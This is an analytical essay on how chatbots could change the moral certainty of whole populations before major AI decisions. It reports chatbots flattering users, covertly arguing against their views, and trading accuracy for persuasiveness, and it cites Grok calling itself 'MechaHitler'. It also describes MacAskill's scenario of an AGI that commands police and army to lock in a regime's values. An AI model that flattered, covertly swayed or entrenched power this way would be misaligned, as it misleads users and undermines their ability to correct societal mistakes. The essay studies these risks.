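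When a chatbot presents characters who disagree, using separate models trained on the writing of different communities could make their disagreement more genuine. But users or the company must still choose the characters. Users may pick only critics they find comfortable, and if the company chooses, it decides which views to include. A character who always raises doubts would be useful in a discussion of a new tax, but could cast unjustified doubt on whether the Holocaust happened.

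Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that several voices demand more effort, and that users may learn to ignore a character whose objections they can predict.

### People enjoy being challenged less

Companies may hesitate to adopt any of these designs if customers dislike them. In Naveed and Fain's four-version experiment, people rated the chatbot that put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first chatbot (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.28), although people in a study may be more patient than ordinary customers.

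Part of the dislike may come from bad design. The opposing chatbot that Song and colleagues built had to contradict whatever the user had just argued, so when people started to agree with it, it switched sides. One participant called it unreliable for this reason, and others found it pushy. A chatbot that raised one strong objection and conceded good points might annoy people less.

Companies could also offer a setting that lets users hear objections to their views. This would fit OpenAI's rule that users may ask for a particular perspective, and users who ask for the other side have little reason to complain of being steered towards it. But the people who choose this setting will probably be those already receptive to opposing views.

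## Which changes across a population would matter for the transition to advanced AI?

A change in moral certainty matters most just before a decision that people can't undo. Societies may soon face several such decisions about AI: who controls the most powerful systems, how to share the wealth they create, and whether the systems have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. People who feel sure of a wrong answer may have little chance to correct it. Too little certainty could also do harm, because people without firm convictions might accept abuses of power that they should resist.

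### How values could become locked in

*Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values becomes so settled that it is very hard to revise. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote about it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for the research organisation Forethought, quotes a passage on how rulers have tried to bring it about. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade lasted until 1229 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

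Rulers have seldom managed to fix a society's values for good, because they die, their successors think differently, and rebels, invaders and inventions upset their plans. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it command of the police and army. It could store copies in several places and reload the original to check that later versions had kept its goals. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or choose the values of the next generation. A zealot might alter their own mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith.

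*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) defines global value lock-in as a narrowing of the wide range of values that powerful actors might adopt. After lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. By this definition, the values that govern ordinary people could be locked in even if those people continued to disagree widely.

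Lock-in can happen in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can keep power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Whether they can keep power indefinitely depends on how fast the risk of losing it falls. If that risk stayed at 10% at every stage, they would eventually lose power, but if it began at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

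MacAskill argues that societies could stop changing even though they have always changed until now, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that change can stop, and MacAskill isn't confident that the technologies needed for lock-in will arrive. But anyone who thinks there is even a modest chance of lock-in has a reason to care what the public believes, and how firmly, when AGI arrives.

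### Wei Dai's two worries

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks AI could corrupt human values even if it does what people ask. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists this among the dangers that researchers and policymakers still neglect. Machine learning systems that work well on familiar data often fail on unfamiliar data, and attackers can design inputs that fool them. Dai suspects human values are similar, and lead to sensible judgments only in the sorts of situation people are used to.

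An obedient AI could take people outside that range by accident. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent pleasures as hard to resist as the most addictive games. If someone asked it for the best moral arguments on some question, it might find ones that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

Other people could use AI to change someone's values on purpose, and in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks that attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily test whether a target has adopted a new value, while a defender has the much harder task of telling manipulation apart from a good argument. Dai suggests that a reliable defence may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take decades to develop.

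Dai also worries that values could become fixed too early. In Dai's view, people often get their moral beliefs by competing for status, winning approval by displaying the virtues their group admires. They may not feel confused about morality or see any need to reflect on it. Someone like this could tell an AI to act on their current views and block any message that might change those views. A person who is unsure and wants to hear new arguments can't protect themselves in the same way, so people who are already certain would have an advantage.

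One reply is that people can reason step by step as well as react quickly to moral questions, and such reasoning has worked well in settings quite unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that quick reactions and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can fail in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to the conclusion they wanted. The chatbot experiments offer some support for both sides. Chatbots have talked people out of false beliefs with good evidence, but the largest persuasion study found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

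### Camps that cannot compromise

If chatbots mostly give users reasons for their own side, opposing groups could become too sure of their views to make a deal. To someone with strong moral conviction about an issue, their position can seem as evident as 2 + 2 = 4, according to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025). Few people would compromise on something that seems so evident. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* (2015) notes that people with strong moral convictions are also worse at thinking of ways to resolve disagreements.

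AI might also produce more uncompromising views for people to adopt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread. In the past, a belief needed human followers, so one that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could generate and test new variants much faster, including "more absolutist moral frameworks". Societies would then have less time to learn how to resist the harmful ones. This is a prediction, not a measured trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

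If people become more certain of their views, a deal can become impossible even though nobody's preferred outcome has changed. Suppose one group wants AI companies to pay 20% of their profits to the public and another wants 80%. If each would accept anything within 35 points of its ideal, they can agree on any figure from 45% to 55%. If they become more certain and will move only 25 points, the first group will accept at most 45% and the second at least 55%, so they cannot agree. Ordinary polls would not detect this, because each group would still name the same ideal figure. Researchers would need to ask people for the worst deal they would accept and repeat the question over several years, treating a growing gap between the two sides' limits as a warning sign.

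But deadlock could also be useful, because it stops two opposing camps from locking in a shared mistake. This protection is weak if the technology keeps advancing while they disagree. For example, companies keep the profits from AI until legislators agree on how to share them.

### Early agreement on a mistaken view

A population could also agree too soon. If most people hear similar reasons from a few chatbots, they may settle on an answer before anyone has found the best objections to it. Some may then take this agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

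In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to distrust moral agreement. People may agree because disagreeing would bring them trouble. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People may also agree because they haven't thought for long, just as two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whatever direction each takes. After 100 miles they may be very far apart.

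MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people corrected many past moral mistakes because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could an AI system whose designers had made it enjoy serving people and never complain. If the public wrongly decided that such systems had no moral status, the systems might never give anyone a reason to reconsider. The opposite mistake could also do harm, since it would be hard to take rights back from AI systems that already used them to own property or vote.

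Agreement alone is therefore a poor warning sign, because people also agree when they have learned the truth. A rapid rise in agreement about the moral status of AI would be more worrying if fewer people could state a serious objection to the popular view. Researchers could also check whether people's reasons had become more alike. Governments could reduce the harm from a mistaken consensus by making early decisions expire unless legislators renew them. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open.

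### A general loss of conviction

Chatbots that present every question as finely balanced might leave people with fewer moral convictions. This could make politics calmer but also weaken resistance to abuses of power. *Moral and religious convictions* describes independence from authorities and peers as the most consistently replicated effect of moral conviction. If people see an election result as a technical dispute rather than a moral matter, they may wait to be told what to do instead of refusing to help a president overturn it.

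People with stronger moral convictions also tend to protest more. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites an analysis of 36 studies, with 24,708 people in all, that found a correlation of 0.36 between moral conviction or obligation and taking part in protests. Differences in conviction or obligation therefore account for about 13% of the variation in protest (0.36²). This doesn't prove that conviction causes protest, since joining a movement may also strengthen people's convictions. But if conviction does contribute, a society that lost much of it would probably have fewer people willing to take risks to stop a seizure of power.

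Moral conviction can also serve bad causes. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, credit it with giving people the courage to oppose injustice at personal cost, but also link it to dogmatism, vigilantism and violence. In *Promoting or Opposing Social Change*, moral conviction helped explain why some people intended to protest for the traditional family and others for the rights of unmarried couples. Less conviction might therefore leave fewer people willing to defend democracy, but also fewer willing to attack it. Which effect would matter more probably depends on who holds power at the time.

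No experiment has shown that chatbots reduce moral conviction, and few have tried to measure it. Researchers could look for a decline by asking the same people every year how far their views on rigged elections, torture and secret surveillance are a matter of right and wrong. A fall in those ratings would matter much more than a fall in conviction about plastic straws, for example. It would be more worrying if people also became less willing to refuse an order they thought was wrong.

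### A few companies or governments with influence over values

The company that trains a popular chatbot can change its answers for every user at once, and a government may be able to pressure the company into doing so. Some changes go obviously wrong. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after its developer, xAI, updated its instructions, as Henry Farrell and co-authors recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A slight bias in answers about AI regulation, introduced by a company that stands to lose money from that regulation, would be harder to notice.

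In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that secretly argued against users' views shifted those views by only 0.034 SD, which is somewhat reassuring. A shift that small could still decide a close vote. If opinion is evenly split and follows a bell curve, it would move about 1.4% of people across the midpoint, assuming everyone uses the same slanted chatbot. Rival chatbots, newspapers and auditors could all reduce the effect, and users in the trial did notice some bias.

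Government control would weaken most of these protections. A state could ban foreign chatbots, require domestic ones to promote its values, and punish people who audit them. It could also teach those values through AI tutors from early childhood, and trials of adults provide little evidence about how that would affect children.

Auditors could look for this by asking each chatbot the same questions before and after every update, while pollsters tracked its users' opinions. If a chatbot's answers on AI regulation suddenly shifted, and its users' opinions then moved the same way while those of other chatbots' users did not, the update would be a likely cause. A sudden ban on such audits would itself be a warning sign.

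### New questions on which opinion moves easily

Few people have settled views on whether an AI system can be wronged, or who should own what it produces. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that nobody has worked out how people and AI beings should live together, and that "I have no clue what that good society looks like." In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots moved opinions on a little-known drug measure much further than opinions on Trump and Harris. Opinions on AI rights may be more like those on the drug measure, and so easier for chatbots to move.

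It isn't necessarily bad that people can easily change their minds about a new question, since they have had little time to think about it. The effects may also fade, but the danger is that a decision will be made first. Suppose a company's chatbots raise support for a law from 45% to 54%, and two-thirds of the gain disappears within two months. Support will then be 48%, but if the vote takes place the day after the campaign, the law will pass. People who profit from it will then have a reason to defend it and money to do so.

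Pollsters could detect this instability by asking the same people about AI rights twice, a month apart, with different wording. They could also randomly assign people to hear the case for or against. If the answers depend heavily on the wording or on which argument people heard, a single poll or referendum is a poor basis for a permanent decision. On a new question, very unstable answers show that few people have made up their minds, though stable answers aren't always thoughtful.

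### Whether public opinion would decide much

The importance of all five changes depends on public opinion influencing what happens, but a small number of executives, officials and military leaders may make the most important decisions about AI. If so, a change in their certainty could matter more than a change in everyone else's. MacAskill expects AGI to concentrate power further, which would strengthen this objection. He notes that a dictator wouldn't have to justify their moral views to anyone who disagreed.

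Chatbots may soon be among the advisers of powerful people. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would fit this preference. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're absolutely right, Senator* argues that American politicians already leave much policy thinking to staff and lobbyists. If the staff, the lobbyists and the politician all consult the same model, the politician could hear the same view three times, and it could look like agreement among three separate sources. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, so experiments on flattery with legislators and their staff would be useful.

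Another objection is that the effects are too small or too slow to matter. Many measured effects on political attitudes fade within weeks, and whole cultures usually take decades to change. If AGI arrives within a few years, chatbots may not have time to change a population's values much beforehand. But a fast transition would also leave less time to correct mistakes, and opinions on new questions can shift quickly. So the objection applies more to a slow hardening of old disputes, such as abortion, than to a sudden swing of opinion on AI rights.

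### Organised publics

Farrell and co-authors argue that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to what individuals believe. People mostly form their political views in groups, and they get results through lasting organisations such as parties, unions and churches. They call such groups *publics*, meaning people who share a problem, recognise it and act on it together.

Its main example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, Black barbershops, child-care centres and white working-class people in rural areas. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The disagreement could easily have split ISAIAH, but its organisers had met for four hours every other Monday,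 and its leaders every month, to practise working through such conflicts. The group stayed together, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

This is a single success, described mostly by the group's former director, but it suggests that people can keep opposing moral convictions and still make a deal. If that is right, hardened views are most dangerous where people have no lasting organisation to bargain in. Chatbots could then do more harm by replacing the meetings where people bargain than by changing their views. Farrell and co-authors worry, for example, that campaigns will use AI to send each voter a personal appeal instead of building a coalition. Voters won over separately have little reason to keep working together when their interests clash.

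Organised publics can also do harm or move slowly. According to the essay, civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Doctors, patients and donors' families in the United States took ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating kidneys, and there may be less time for decisions about AGI. Individual beliefs still matter because they affect which groups people join and what those groups fight for. But a survey of moral certainty would be a better guide to a country's future if it also asked people whether they belong to a group where they regularly meet people they disagree with.

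### Reflection and conviction

People would be better off if their certainty rose after strong evidence, fell after a strong objection, and didn't change when a chatbot merely repeated their own view. In the number game run by Batista and Griffiths, people instead became more confident in wrong guesses when the chatbot showed them only examples that fitted those guesses.

It would also help if more people were willing to bargain without first agreeing on values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so they agree that Bob will start recycling and Annie will stop dropping litter. Both think the world has improved, and neither has had to change their mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that groups with different moral views could make much larger trades in future.

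People disagree more about whether greater moral doubt would be welcome. Defenders of reflection, such as Dai, think present values may contain serious mistakes that nobody has noticed, as past values did. They want to keep big decisions open until people have had time to find those mistakes, perhaps with the help of better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people want this. They suspect that many would reject open-ended moral reflection, or see the person they might become after it as an unwelcome stranger.

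Defenders of conviction worry more about people who know what is right but fail to act on it. They think campaigners against slavery needed courage more than further arguments, and that a public that keeps doubting itself is easy to rule. Some would go further and protect good values permanently. MacAskill acknowledges the appeal of this, since leaving a society's values open to change carries some risk that fascist values will one day replace them.

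The two sides disagree partly about what the main danger is. If today's widely shared values are roughly right, the main threat is from people who would violate them, and conviction is a good defence. But conviction would also make those values harder to correct if they are badly wrong. A person can treat different questions differently, and be certain that nobody should seize power by force but unsure whether an AI system can suffer. Even so, the two sides would often reach different decisions. If a government proposed to build today's human rights law into the AI systems that will enforce it for centuries, defenders of reflection would ask for an expiry date, and many defenders of conviction would see that date as the law's greatest weakness.
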